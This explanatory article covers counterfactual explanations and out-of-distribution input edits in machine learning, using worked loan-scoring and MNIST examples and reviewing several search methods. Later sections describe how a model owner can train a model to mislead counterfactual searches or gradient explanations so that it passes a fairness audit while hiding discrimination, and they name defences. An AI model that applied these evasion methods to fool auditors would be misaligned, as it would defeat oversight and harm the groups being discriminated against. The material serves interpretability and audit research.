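# Counterfactual explanations within the data distribution and input edits outside it

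## What counterfactual explanations and input edits are

Counterfactual explanations and input edits are two ways to find out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Both start from a real input, such as a loan application, a chest X-ray or a prompt to a language model. Someone changes the input, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. If a loan model refuses an applicant but approves the same application when the salary is €5,000 higher, salary played some part in the refusal.

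The term "counterfactual" comes from philosophy, where it covers sentences about what would have happened if something had been different. On David Lewis's account, such a sentence is true if the consequence holds in the closest possible world where the condition holds. Freiesleben's *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) traces how Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell applied this idea to automated decisions in 2017. They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it and work out what to do next. An input edit is the ordinary experimental step of changing one thing and observing what happens, and it has no comparable theory behind it.

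### Terms

A model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x), which may be a class ("approve", "refuse") or a score. A feature is a part or property of the input that one could vary, such as the salary entry on a form, a single pixel, or a visible property that spreads over many pixels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use "feature" for a meaningful piece of information in a network's activations. One can change an input without knowing anything about features in this second sense.

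The data distribution describes which combinations of features occur in a model's inputs and how often. The distribution of the training examples and that of the inputs the model receives in use can diverge. An input is in-distribution if it is likely under the distribution in question and out-of-distribution if it is unlikely. Many papers use the term "data manifold" instead. Real examples are pictured as lying on a thin, curved surface inside a much larger space of possible inputs, and an input is on-manifold if it lies on that surface and off-manifold if it doesn't.

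An input can be in-distribution even if it never appeared in the training data. Freiesleben imagines a loan model with only two features, salary and number of pets. An applicant with €29,000 and four pets may well turn up tomorrow, and so counts as in-distribution even if the training data held no such person. A negative number of pets is impossible, and an applicant with five million pets is conceivable but will never turn up, so both are out-of-distribution. Harder cases require an estimate of where the distribution ends. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) makes this estimate with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted examples. It restores inputs that resemble its training data well and other inputs badly, so a large restoration error marks an input as an outlier.

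A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input for which the model gives a different, specified output. Most methods look for the smallest change that will do. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, sets this out as a constrained search, which for a wanted output y⁺ reads:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y⁺ and x′ ∈ P

Here x is the original input, x′ the changed one, d a measure of distance, and P an optional set of inputs that count as plausible. Requiring the smallest change helps exclude features that don't affect the model's decision. Freiesleben describes two accepted applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, one slightly further from the original than the other. If gender makes no difference to the model, an explanation based on the more distant application would still list gender among the changes, and the applicant would take it for a cause.

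An input edit is a deliberate change to an input, made to see whether and how the output changes. The person making the edit does not specify an output beforehand, and an unchanged output also counts as a result.

Not every x′ makes a good explanation. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the specified output for it, which can be checked by running the model once. It is plausible if it could have come from the data distribution of the target class. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, write this as x′ ~ p(x | y⁺), where p is the true distribution of examples in class y⁺. The target class matters because an application can be typical of those refused and still resemble none of those approved.

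Faithfulness has nearly the same formula. Altmeyer and colleagues replace p with p_θ, the distribution that the model's parameters θ imply, so the comparison is with what the model has learned about the data. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful if its realism comes from another tool, typically a generative model (one trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data). A valid explanation can also be unfaithful, since very different inputs can get the same output.

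A change is feasible if the person or system concerned could actually undergo it. An x′ with an age of 30 may be plausible, since many approved applicants are 30, but a refused applicant who is 60 cannot become 30. Usage of this term varies more than usage of the others. *Causal Machine Learning* treats feasibility as a matter of which features can change at all and which ones a person can act on. *FACE* (2019), which introduced the search method of that name, also considers how x′ is reached, and requires a path from x to x′ through regions where real examples are dense. Such a path is often longer than the straight line, and *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates this trade-off by drawing both paths across the same data.

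### Two separate choices

Anyone who changes an input to learn about a model makes two choices that are easy to confuse. The first is whether to choose an output and search for an input that produces it, or to choose a change and observe the output. The second is whether the changed input has to stay in-distribution.

Part of the confusion comes from defining counterfactuals as inputs that are likely under the data distribution. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) do this in *Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation*. They define a counterfactual as the nearest input with the wanted output among those whose probability under the data distribution exceeds a threshold. They contrast it with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool a model. The search for an adversarial example has no probability threshold, and they expect it to end outside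 the distribution most of the time. Freiesleben instead calls an input adversarial because the model gets it wrong, so a classifier that never made a mistake would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Under this definition, realistic inputs can also be adversarial, since some of them do fool models.

It seems cleaner to keep the two choices apart. The loan model with salary and pets supplies a case of each combination.

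| | Changed input is in-distribution | Changed input is out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Fix the output, search for an input** | Wanted: approval. An applicant with €28,000 and one pet gets it at €29,000. | Wanted: approval. An applicant with €10,000 and no pets gets it with 22 pets. |
| **Fix the change, read the output** | Give an applicant with €29,000 and three pets a fourth pet, and see what the model decides. | Give the same applicant five million pets, and see what the model decides. |

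Both search results come from Freiesleben. A search ends at 22 pets if its distance measure gives little weight to changes in the number of pets. The search does not take into account that people on €10,000 a year do not keep 22 pets.

Published methods that fix the change also come in both kinds. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compare two ways of holding some features of an example constant while replacing the rest. One fills the gaps from another example picked at random. With handwritten digits, the result is a jumble of two images that nobody would write. The other draws the missing features from their distribution given the ones that stay, so the result still looks like a digit. (Both serve to compute Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the features.)

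### Four models that agree on every applicant

A small example shows what hangs on the choice. Suppose a loan model takes two features, x1 and x2, that are equal for every applicant, in the training data and in use alike. The common value is 0 for 40% of applicants, 1 for 30%, 2 for 20% and 3 for 10%, which gives a mean of 1. The bank approves any score of 3 or more. It might be running any of these four models:

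- f = x1
- g = x2
- h = (x1 + x2)/2
- k = x1 − 5(x1 − x2)²

Whenever x1 equals x2, all four return that shared value. They approve the same 10% of applicants, and no test on real applicants, however large, could tell them apart.

| Input (x1, x2) | f | g | h | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the applicant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 3), in-distribution | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 2), out-of-distribution | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | −2 |
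| (2, 3), out-of-distribution | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −3 |

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant at (2, 2). The only approved applicants are at (3, 3), so (3, 3) is the in-distribution counterfactual whichever model the bank uses. This counterfactual is valid and plausible, and it correctly shows the applicant what an approved application looks like, but it doesn't show which of the four functions produced the refusal.

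Raising x1 alone separates them at once. Under g the score stays at 2, so g does not use x1 here. Under f it rises by a full point and under h by half a point. If the law forbade the bank to use x1, a regulator would want exactly this experiment, because f breaks the rule and g does not. (Whether the difference matters to applicants is less clear, given that both models decide every real case alike.)

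Under k, the same edit lowers the score from 2 to −2, and lowering x1 to 1 instead gives −4. These changes expose the squared term, which is part of the function but is zero for every real applicant. Across real applicants, the score under k rises one point for each one-point rise in the common value, just as it does under f. Someone who saw only the scores 2, −2 and −4 might wrongly conclude that a higher x1 counts against applicants, or that the model gives unusually high scores to applicants at 2.

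Fixing the output does not by itself keep the search within the data distribution. If the search covers all whole values from 0 to 3 and does not require x1 to equal x2, the nearest approved input is (3, 2) under f and (2, 3) under g, so the result distinguishes f from g. The nearest approved input is (3, 3) under both h and k, so the result does not distinguish h from k.

The example extends one by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, where the function is x1 and the data always have x1 = x2. Such situations are common. Frye and colleagues point out that whenever features obey a constraint in the data, one can add that constraint to a model's formula without changing its output on any real input. In the example, the constraint is x1 − x2 = 0. Subtracting x1 − x2 from f gives g, and subtracting five times its square from f gives k.

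Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a general version for gradient-based explanations, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature. Suppose the data lie on a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional input space. For any classifier and any target explanation, there is a second classifier that agrees with the first everywhere on the surface and whose gradients match the target with a mean squared error of at most d/D, once both are suitably scaled. For images, d is usually far smaller than D, so the match can be close. This is possible because training constrains the classifier only along the surface, and most directions lead off it.

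Their example is a bank that discriminates against women. Its model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds taxes as a third feature, which always equal 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the weighted sum. This term is zero for every real applicant, so the decisions stay the same. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, about 400 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so a gradient explanation makes gender look negligible. Switching gender from −1 to 1 while leaving income and taxes alone still reveals the discrimination, because it keeps the tax constraint intact and shifts the weighted sum by 1.8 in both models. So an edit can stay in-distribution and still expose what a model uses, provided that the suspected feature varies independently in the data, which x1 never does in the four-model example.

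Researchers disagree about how much weight the result at (3, 2) should carry. Janzing and colleagues want to explain the function itself. If f ignores x2, they consider x2 irrelevant and think it is a mistake to give it credit because it happens to match x1. Frye and colleagues object that off-manifold inputs lie outside the domain the model was trained on, where its behaviour may be erratic. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call such outputs extrapolation. It is also unclear which outputs would be correct, because points outside the training distribution have no natural labels, as *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) observes. No applicant exists at (3, 2), so nobody can say that −2 is the wrong score for one.

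These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they address different questions. The edit is the right way to find out which columns the function reads, and the in-distribution counterfactual is useless for that. The −2 doesn't matter to how the bank treats its applicants as long as x1 and x2 stay equal in practice. It would matter a great deal if they stopped being equal, and whether that could happen depends on what the two numbers measure.

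### Changing the input and changing the world

Suppose x1 is the income an applicant states on the form and x2 is the income the employer confirms. If the applicant gets a raise and reports it, both numbers rise and the new input is (3, 3). If the applicant only writes a higher figure on the form, the new input is (3, 2). Model f would approve the loan despite the lie, while model k would refuse it with a score of −2. The squared term would then be a sensible check against fraud, whether or not anyone intended it as one.

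Janzing and colleagues mark this distinction in their notation, using separate symbols for the true features of an object and the values someone plugs into the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but an edit sets the plugged-in values and leaves the object as it was. An edit relies only on the causal fact that a program's inputs cause its output, so it neither requires nor provides knowledge of how income, age or illness affect one another. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) makes this point for the simplest case, switching one feature on and off while holding all others constant. The difference in predicted outcome is a fact about the model and does not in general show that the feature causes the outcome in real life.

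Freiesleben begins with the explanation that the loan applicant would have got the loan if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one fewer outstanding loan. This is true of the model, but earning more and paying off debt take time. By the time she has done both, she may be five years older and the model may reject her for her age, or the bank may have switched to another algorithm. Lying about having two more pets, by contrast, changes only the input and not her circumstances, but it takes no effort and works immediately, since the bank is unlikely to check.

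The word "counterfactual" makes the gap easy to miss because it has a stricter meaning in the study of causation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* defines a counterfactual query as a question about what would have followed in an actual case if an intervention had changed one variable while all outside factors stayed the same. Answering such a question about the applicant would require a causal model of how a raise affects her savings, taxes and debts, and a search for the nearest approved input contains no such model. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) likewise holds that counterfactual explanations are not counterfactuals in the sense of Judea Pearl's causal models, despite frequent claims that they are.

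Changes in the world can also shift the data distribution. In the discriminating bank's model, the extra term is zero only because taxes are 0.4 times income. If the government raised the rate to 0.5, every new applicant would have a combination of income and taxes outside the training distribution. The term would then equal −100 times income, which would outweigh the gender and income terms combined, and the bank would start refusing people it used to approve.

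## A refused loan: searching for a realistic accepted application

A bank scores each loan application by adding the applicant's income to twice her savings, both in thousands of euros, and accepts any score of 100 or more. It refuses an applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 10, written (60, 10), because she scores 80. She asks what an accepted application would have looked like. Any application that scores at least 100 is a correct answer, so the difficulty is choosing which one to show her.

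### The search objective

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this choice into a minimisation problem, and many later methods build on it. Their procedure does not impose f(x′) = y⁺ as a strict condition but penalises any miss, by looking for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

c · (f(x′) − y⁺)² + d(x, x′)

The squared part is the prediction loss, which is zero when the model gives exactly the wanted output, and c sets how much a missed target weighs against distance. The search finds the best x′ for one value of c, raises c and repeats, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. This is model training the other way round. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights, whereas the search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the example. Any optimiser that can train the model can usually run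 the search as well. (Run on images, the same search produces adversarial examples.)

For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and squared straight-line distance, one can solve the problem by hand. Dividing the sum by c moves the weight onto the distance, where it becomes λ = 1/c. Write δ for the change x′ − x and m for the shortfall y⁺ − f(x). The quantity to minimise is then

(w·δ − m)² + λ|δ|²

Setting its derivative to zero gives λδ = (m − w·δ)w. The right-hand side is a number times w, so δ must point in the same direction as w. Substituting δ = t·w gives λt = m − t|w|², so t = m/(λ + |w|²) and

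δ = m·w / (λ + |w|²)

Each feature changes in proportion to its weight. The score rises by m|w|²/(λ + |w|²), which is less than m whenever λ is above zero. A search with any fixed λ above zero therefore stops short of the target, so the procedure has to keep lowering λ (or raising c).

In the loan example w = (1, 2), so |w|² = 5, and the shortfall m is 20.

| λ | Change (income, savings) | New application | Score |
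|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (2, 4) | (62, 14) | 90 |
| 1 | (3.3, 6.7) | (63.3, 16.7) | 96.7 |
| 0.1 | (3.9, 7.8) | (63.9, 17.8) | 99.6 |
| towards 0 | (4, 8) | (64, 18) | 100 |

The search ends at (64, 18), at a distance of √(4² + 8²) = 8.9. No accepted application is nearer in a straight line.

### How the distance measure decides the answer

Straight-line distance treats €1,000 of income and €1,000 of savings as equally large changes. Wachter and colleagues instead recommend dividing the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between an applicant's value and the median, and adding up the results. A change of 10 then counts for less in a feature that varies a lot between applicants than in one that hardly varies.

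Adding up absolute changes also favours changing few features. With a linear score, the whole change goes into the feature with the largest product of weight and MAD. If the MAD is 20 for income and 4 for savings, the products are 20 and 8, and the answer is (80, 10), which means earning €20,000 more. If the MAD for income is only 5 and the bank's rule stays the same, the products are 5 and 8, and the answer becomes (60, 20), which means saving €10,000 more.

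Wachter and colleagues show that a poorly chosen distance measure can produce impossible counterfactuals. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would bring each of five students to the average prediction. The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black. For a white student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a search with plain squared distance changed race to −1.0. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the search raised the student's grade-point average to an impossible 8.4. Grade-point averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a change that is large for a grade-point average adds little to the plain distance. With the MAD-weighted measure, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

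For both black students in the group, the counterfactual raised the exam score and changed race to white, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network ignores race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, and they came from the same network. A single counterfactual gives one set of changes that would be enough to change the prediction, and the model may also use features outside that set.

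The method also treats features as if they could change independently. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly by how they expect the explanations to be used. Someone checking her file for mistakes doesn't need to know how income affects savings, because a typing error in one entry doesn't change the other. If she really has savings of 20, she can learn from (60, 20) that correcting the record would get her the loan. The assumption is much worse for someone planning what to do over the next few years.

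### Keeping the search near real applicants

Suppose that no past applicant with an income below 70 had savings above 12. Then (64, 18) is out-of-distribution for the bank's past applicants. Limiting each feature to the range seen in training, as Wachter and colleagues did in a second experiment on diabetes risk, does not exclude this point, because many applicants may earn 64 and many others may have saved 18.

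The search could include a rule that excludes the missing combination. The answer then moves to (70, 15), the nearest point with a score of 100 where the rule no longer applies, at a distance of 11.2. But avoiding one known gap does not guarantee that the answer is close to a real applicant. Suppose the accepted applicant in the bank's records who is nearest to the refused applicant is at (78, 12), with a score of 102. The distance between them is 18.1, about twice the distance to (64, 18).

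**Outlier penalties.** A more general approach measures how isolated a candidate x′ is from real examples. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, does so in four steps:

1. Find the k real examples nearest to x′.
2. Measure the distance to each. If a neighbour's own k-th nearest neighbour is further away than that, use the larger distance.
3. Average these distances and take the inverse. The result is the local density at x′.
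4. Compute the same density for each neighbour, and divide the neighbours' average by the density at x′.

A value near 1 means that the area around x′ is about as crowded as the areas around its neighbours. A value well above 1 means that x′ is an outlier. Because the comparison is local, a gap of 10 can be normal among a few scattered high earners but very unusual where applicants are close together.

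*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple version with k = 1. It divides the distance from x′ to the nearest accepted example by that example's distance to its own nearest accepted neighbour, and counts anything above 1 as an outlier. Suppose (78, 12) is the accepted applicant nearest to both (64, 18) and (70, 15), and its own nearest accepted neighbour is 3 away. Then (64, 18) scores 15.2/3 = 5.1 and (70, 15) scores 8.5/3 = 2.8, so both are outliers. If that neighbour were 10 away instead, (70, 15) would score 0.85 and pass. The threshold is strict enough that even a real accepted applicant can count as an outlier. With the neighbour 3 away, an accepted applicant who was 4 away from (78, 12) and had no nearer accepted neighbour would score 1.3.

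A search can use such a score as a penalty, which lets it trade some realism for a shorter distance, or as a hard limit. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses a hard limit, giving no penalty to candidates on the right side of the LOF threshold and an infinite penalty to all others. A hard limit may leave the search with nothing to return. In *ACE*, a high score means a typical point, so before reusing a threshold from another paper, one has to check whether high scores mean the same thing there.

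**Paths through the data.** To find the kind of path that *FACE* requires, we can move from one past applicant to another in steps of, say, 7 or less. The direct step from (60, 10) to (78, 12) is too long, but a route through past applicants at (66, 11) and (72, 11) takes steps of 6.1, 6.0 and 6.1, while the score rises from 80 to 88, 94 and 102. The search compares the lengths of all such routes and returns the accepted applicant at the end of the shortest. An accepted applicant who was nearer in a straight line but across a gap in the data would have a longer route than (78, 12), or no route at all.

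**Latent-space search.** A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. An encoder compresses an application into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder G turns z back into an application. Training pushes the two to reproduce real applications and keeps the values of z close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that decoding a typical z should give something realistic. REVISE, a method that Joshi and colleagues published in 2019, searches over z instead of x′. In the notation above, the sum becomes

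c · (f(G(z)) − y⁺)² + d(x, G(z))

If the decoder never saw savings above 12 with an income below 70, it had little reason to learn to produce them, so (64, 18) should be hard to reach. Realism now depends on how well the decoder learned the data. A decoder that fills the gap by blending neighbouring groups would offer combinations that nobody has, and one that learned a rare group poorly would hide real options from its members. (For images, diffusion models do the decoder's job.)

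**Dependencies between features.** *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) presents DANCE, a search method that penalises candidates that break relations between features. The relations can be learned from data or supplied by an expert. Some are linear, and others give the probability of one feature's value given the values of others, such as a probability of zero that a man is pregnant. In the loan example, suppose that each additional €9,000 of income goes with an additional €1,000 of savings. A rise of 1 in income then adds 1 + 2/9 to the score, so the applicant's income must rise by 16.4, which takes her to (76.4, 11.8).

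Bobek and colleagues treat such relations as constraints on plausibility and do not claim that they are valid causal models. This caution is sensible, because knowing that better-paid applicants have slightly higher savings does not tell us what a raise would do to this applicant's savings. A causal model can even contradict the pattern in the data. If income affects savings but savings do not affect income, saving another €10,000 leaves her income unchanged and takes her from (60, 10) to (60, 20). A causal constraint would allow this counterfactual, but an outlier check would reject it.

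### Two methods from 2026

Two recent methods combine these ideas. The first, *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026), puts the outlier check inside the search. It lists a grid of possible values for each feature and builds up changes one feature at a time, from small to large. Whenever it reaches an accepted application, it uses an isolation forest to check whether the application is an outlier. An isolation forest is a set of decision trees that split the data into ever smaller groups. An outlier ends up alone after only a few splits, so a short path through the trees identifies it. If the application is an outlier, the search continues, because a larger change may lead back into the data.

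Checking for outliers during the search gives different results from discarding them afterwards. In the loan example, a search that stopped at (64, 18) and then discarded it would return nothing, while one that continued could reach a point near (78, 12). The forest can also evaluate an application before all its features are set. If it classifies the values chosen so far as an outlier, P2CE skips every application that contains them. P2CE also saves time by using Shapley values to estimate the highest score the remaining changes could produce. The estimate has an error term, so P2CE may occasionally discard a good answer.

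de Oliveira and colleagues tested P2CE on 50 refused people from each of three datasets: two on credit risk (German Credit and Taiwan) and one on income from the US census (Adult). They compared it with MAPOCAM, its predecessor without the outlier check, and with DiCE, which generates several diverse counterfactuals per person. All the methods explained the same two kinds of model, boosted decision trees and a neural network. The figures are the percentages of counterfactuals that counted as outliers.

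| Dataset and model | MAPOCAM | DiCE | P2CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, trees | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Taiwan, trees | 13 | 83 | 6 |
| Adult, trees | 14 | 90 | 1 |
| German Credit, neural network | 14 | 20 | 5 |
| Taiwan, neural network | 11 | 93 | 1 |
| Adult, neural network | 58 | 87 | 11 |

P2CE was also much faster than MAPOCAM on some tasks, taking 0.8 seconds instead of 119 for the neural network on the Taiwan data. In a separate test with a linear model on the Adult data, the share of outliers fell from 16% to 2%, but the average distance rose by about a quarter. That test used one counterfactual for each of 50 people, so 2% is a single person. All these tests identified outliers with an extended isolation forest fitted to held-out data. This is closely related to the tool that P2CE uses in its search, so an unrelated outlier measure would have made a harder test.

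One example concerns an unmarried person without a degree who works 30 hours a week. The model predicts a low income, and the search looks for changes that would make it predict a high one. Two of DiCE's four suggestions require a 97-hour working week. P2CE gives three suggestions, all in-distribution: work 52 hours, work 36 hours and make a capital gain of 7,520, or get a degree. But all three also require the person to get married. Married people with these characteristics are common in the data, so the isolation forest does not flag the suggestions as outliers.

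*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) tries to deal with this kind of problem by training a variational autoencoder to output counterfactuals directly. The training penalises wrong outputs, large changes, changes to many features and a high LOF in the latent space. Features that nobody can change, such as race, keep their original values. Two further penalties concern causes. One is for hard constraints, which are rules that people write down, such as that age must not fall or that a higher level of education requires a higher age. The other is for soft constraints, which come from a causal graph. The PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery procedure, drafts this graph by testing which features remain statistically linked when others stay fixed. The training then penalises counterfactuals in which linked features do not vary together or unlinked ones do.

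Markou and colleagues trained one version of FCx on the age rule alone and another on age and education together, and compared them with nine other methods on four datasets. The results on Folktables, a large set of US census records, show most clearly that realism and feasibility do not always occur together. All the methods in this table produced the desired output every time.

| Method | Outliers | Obey the age rule | Obey the age and education rule |
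|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 0 | 4% | 4% |
| REVISE | 0 | 37% | 40% |
| FCx, age rule | 80 | 91% | not reported |
| FCx, age and education rule | 64 | not reported | 84% |

FACE and REVISE produced no outliers, but most of their counterfactuals made people younger. FCx mostly avoided this but produced dozens of outliers. Leaving out the soft constraints lowered FCx's score on the age and education rule from 84% to 71% on this dataset, but only from 83% to 81% on the Adult data.

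These numbers are limited evidence for several reasons. FCx trained on the rules that the test applied, while the other methods in the table did not. The 4% for FACE is suspiciously low, because a person picked at random would be at least as old as the original person about half the time. Something in the set-up may have put FACE at a disadvantage. LOF, as Markou and colleagues define it, compares each counterfactual with the other counterfactuals and not with real people, so a method whose results all clustered in the same unrealistic region would score well. The education rule covers only cases where education rises or stays the same, so a counterfactual that took away someone's degree and made her younger would pass.

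"Feasible" here means only that a counterfactual obeys one or two rules about age and education. That is a useful minimum, but a 45-year-old with two jobs may still be unable to finish a degree, even if the counterfactual allows time for it by raising her age to 49.

### Whether this applicant can get there

The density of the data around (78, 12) shows that such applicants exist, but not that someone now at (60, 10) can become one of them. The applicants with a salary of 78 may be in a different profession, or may have started with a salary of 70. *FACE* comes closer to addressing this by requiring a path, but the intermediate points at (66, 11) and (72, 11) are different people, and perhaps none of them ever moved along it.

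Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, propose using records of the same people at two points in time to compute how each person changed. Their measure is the average distance from the proposed change, x′ − x, to the s most similar changes on record. A low value means that people have made similar changes before.

Suppose four refused applicants in the loan example came back two years later, and their income and savings had changed by (+3, +1), (+5, 0), (+2, +2) and (+8, +1). The move to (78, 12) is a change of (+18, +2), and the most similar recorded change, (+8, +1), is 10 away. The move to (64, 18) is a change of (+4, +8), and the most similar recorded change, (+2, +2), is only 6.3 away. So the out-of-distribution counterfactual, (64, 18), resembles the recorded changes more than the realistic one, (78, 12), does. The path to (78, 12) looks better one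 step at a time, because each step is a change of (+6, +1) or (+6, 0), very close to the recorded (+5, 0). But three such steps would take six years.

A gap in the data does not show that a change is impossible, either. People who earn 64 and have saved 18 may rarely apply because they pay for things out of their savings. If this applicant inherited €8,000 and got a modest raise, she would reach (64, 18) and the bank's rule would accept her. If the bank shows her only (78, 12), she may believe she needs to earn €14,000 more than the rule requires. This argument is strongest for a simple rule like this one, because a complex model may behave erratically where it had no training data.

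Asemota and Hooker first tried their measure on hospital records. They trained a model to predict acute respiratory failure from 1,350 features recorded at admission, and used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients with a positive prediction. A second set of measurements, taken four hours later, showed which changes actually occur. When DiCE could change any feature, 74% of the counterfactuals changed something that had not changed for any patient on record, and about half changed a fixed characteristic such as religion or hospital ward. Fewer than a third of the patients got any counterfactual that met a modest standard of plausibility, roughly that of a change seen once in the training data. When DiCE could change only vital signs, all the counterfactuals met this standard, but DiCE found counterfactuals for only 120 of the patients.

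In their second experiment, Asemota and Hooker built the measure into the search. They used census data and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The data contain no repeated measurements, so they simulated career changes, further education and ageing. An ordinary search reached the wanted prediction in 93% of its attempts, but 84% of its counterfactuals changed features the researchers classed as immutable, such as nationality or marital status. The longitudinal search never changed these features, but it had little opportunity to, because the simulation kept them fixed, even though people do marry and divorce. It succeeded in only 53% of its attempts and found nothing for 22% of people. With a threshold of $30,000, which far more people exceed, it succeeded in 90% of its attempts.

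One of those without an answer was a 33-year-old black woman who had never married and worked as an executive for the federal government. The ordinary search suggested that she become a white husband, or a wife from Scotland. The longitudinal search found no valid change. Asemota and Hooker attribute this to the model, which had learned from the data that women and black people earned less. In a case like hers, failing to find a feasible counterfactual suggests that the model relies on things she cannot change. It doesn't prove this, since a better search or richer records might still reveal a feasible change.

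Records of change do not show whether people changed on purpose, and people might change differently if a bank advised them. Causal graphs would in principle be a more direct way to answer the question, but Asemota and Hooker consider it largely intractable to work out the causal relations among dozens or hundreds of features.

### Models trained to mislead the search

So far we have assumed that the bank is honest and that the search finds the nearest accepted application its constraints allow. Finding it is easy with the linear score, because the sum to minimise has a single lowest point that a downhill search will reach from any start. With a neural network, the same sum can have many separate dips. A downhill search ends in whichever dip it enters, and another dip may contain an accepted application much closer to the applicant's own.

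Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest model owner can exploit this. They imagine an auditor who checks for discrimination by comparing the average distance from refusal to counterfactual in a protected group, such as women, with the average for everyone else. The owner wants to pass the audit and still offer men an easy route to approval. To do both, the owner needs a small secret change δ that, when added to a man's application, makes the search find a much nearer counterfactual. In one example, δ alters a man's age by half a year.

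The training has two stages. In the first, the owner looks for a small δ and model weights that make the model accurate and lead it to accept refused men's applications once δ is added. In the second, the owner keeps δ fixed and adjusts the weights further, so that the two groups' average distances are equal when the search starts from the real applications, but the men's distance is small when it starts from the applications with δ added. As a result, a search that starts from a real application gets stuck in a dip far from it.

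In a test on data about crime in US communities, the protected group was majority-black communities and the favourable decision was a prediction of low crime. With the search of Wachter and colleagues, the manipulated model's average distances were 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the others. Adding δ reduced the distance for the others to 1.8. An ordinary network trained on the same data had average distances of 22.7 and 19.1, so the manipulated model looked fairer to the auditor. The manipulated model's accuracy was 80.9%, against 81.2% for the ordinary one. On German credit data, where the search used seven features instead of 99, adding δ roughly halved the distance.

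Checking the counterfactuals for realism would probably not have exposed the manipulation. Slack and colleagues write that the manipulated models' counterfactuals looked more in-distribution than those of the unmanipulated models. According to the caption of their chart, this was true only of the counterfactuals found after adding δ, while the ones an auditor would see were slightly less realistic than those of the unmanipulated models. Building realism into the search did not help much either. One of the four search methods they attacked pulls each counterfactual towards a real example with the wanted outcome, but adding δ still cut the distance by a factor of 2.6 on the crime data.

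Starting the search from a randomly altered copy of the input was the most effective defence. Even when the owner trained a model against this defence's search, δ reduced the distance by a factor of only 1.2 on the crime data, and the model's accuracy dropped to 75%. Searching over fewer features and using smaller models also helped. *FACE* does not search downhill like this, so the attack does not directly apply to it. An auditor can also test a reported counterfactual without knowing δ. If the auditor finds an accepted input closer to the applicant, using the same distance measure and constraints, then the search missed the nearest one.

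## A handwritten nine turned into a seven: does the explanation describe the classifier?

Altmeyer and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network labels more than 90% of unseen digits correctly. They used three methods to turn an image of a nine, which the network recognises correctly, into an image it classifies as a seven.

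Wachter and colleagues' search, which penalises distance from the original nine, returned an image almost indistinguishable from it. A method by Schut and colleagues has no distance penalty and repeatedly changes the pixels that most raise the network's confidence in "seven". Its result looks like an adversarial example, an image altered to fool a classifier. REVISE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, returned an image that looks much more like a real seven. All three are valid because the network is very confident that each is a seven, so we cannot use validity to decide which one best describes the network.

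The REVISE image makes sense to us, but that is a weak reason to choose it, because the autoencoder learned the shape of a seven from the training images without using the classifier. The classifier guided the search and classified the result as a seven, but almost any accurate digit classifier would classify a clear seven that way.

### Adversarial examples

The altered nine is a typical adversarial example, since it resembles real data and the model misclassifies it. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that reads digits automatically and pays the sender €5 for every letter it misdirects. Someone who could make the system misread digits could collect the money repeatedly. Changing the pixels in a file would not be enough, because the printer, the paper and the camera all affect the image that reaches the model.

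Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. Suppose the score for "seven" is a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, and the weights have an average size of 0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 3.9, although nobody would notice the change in any single pixel.

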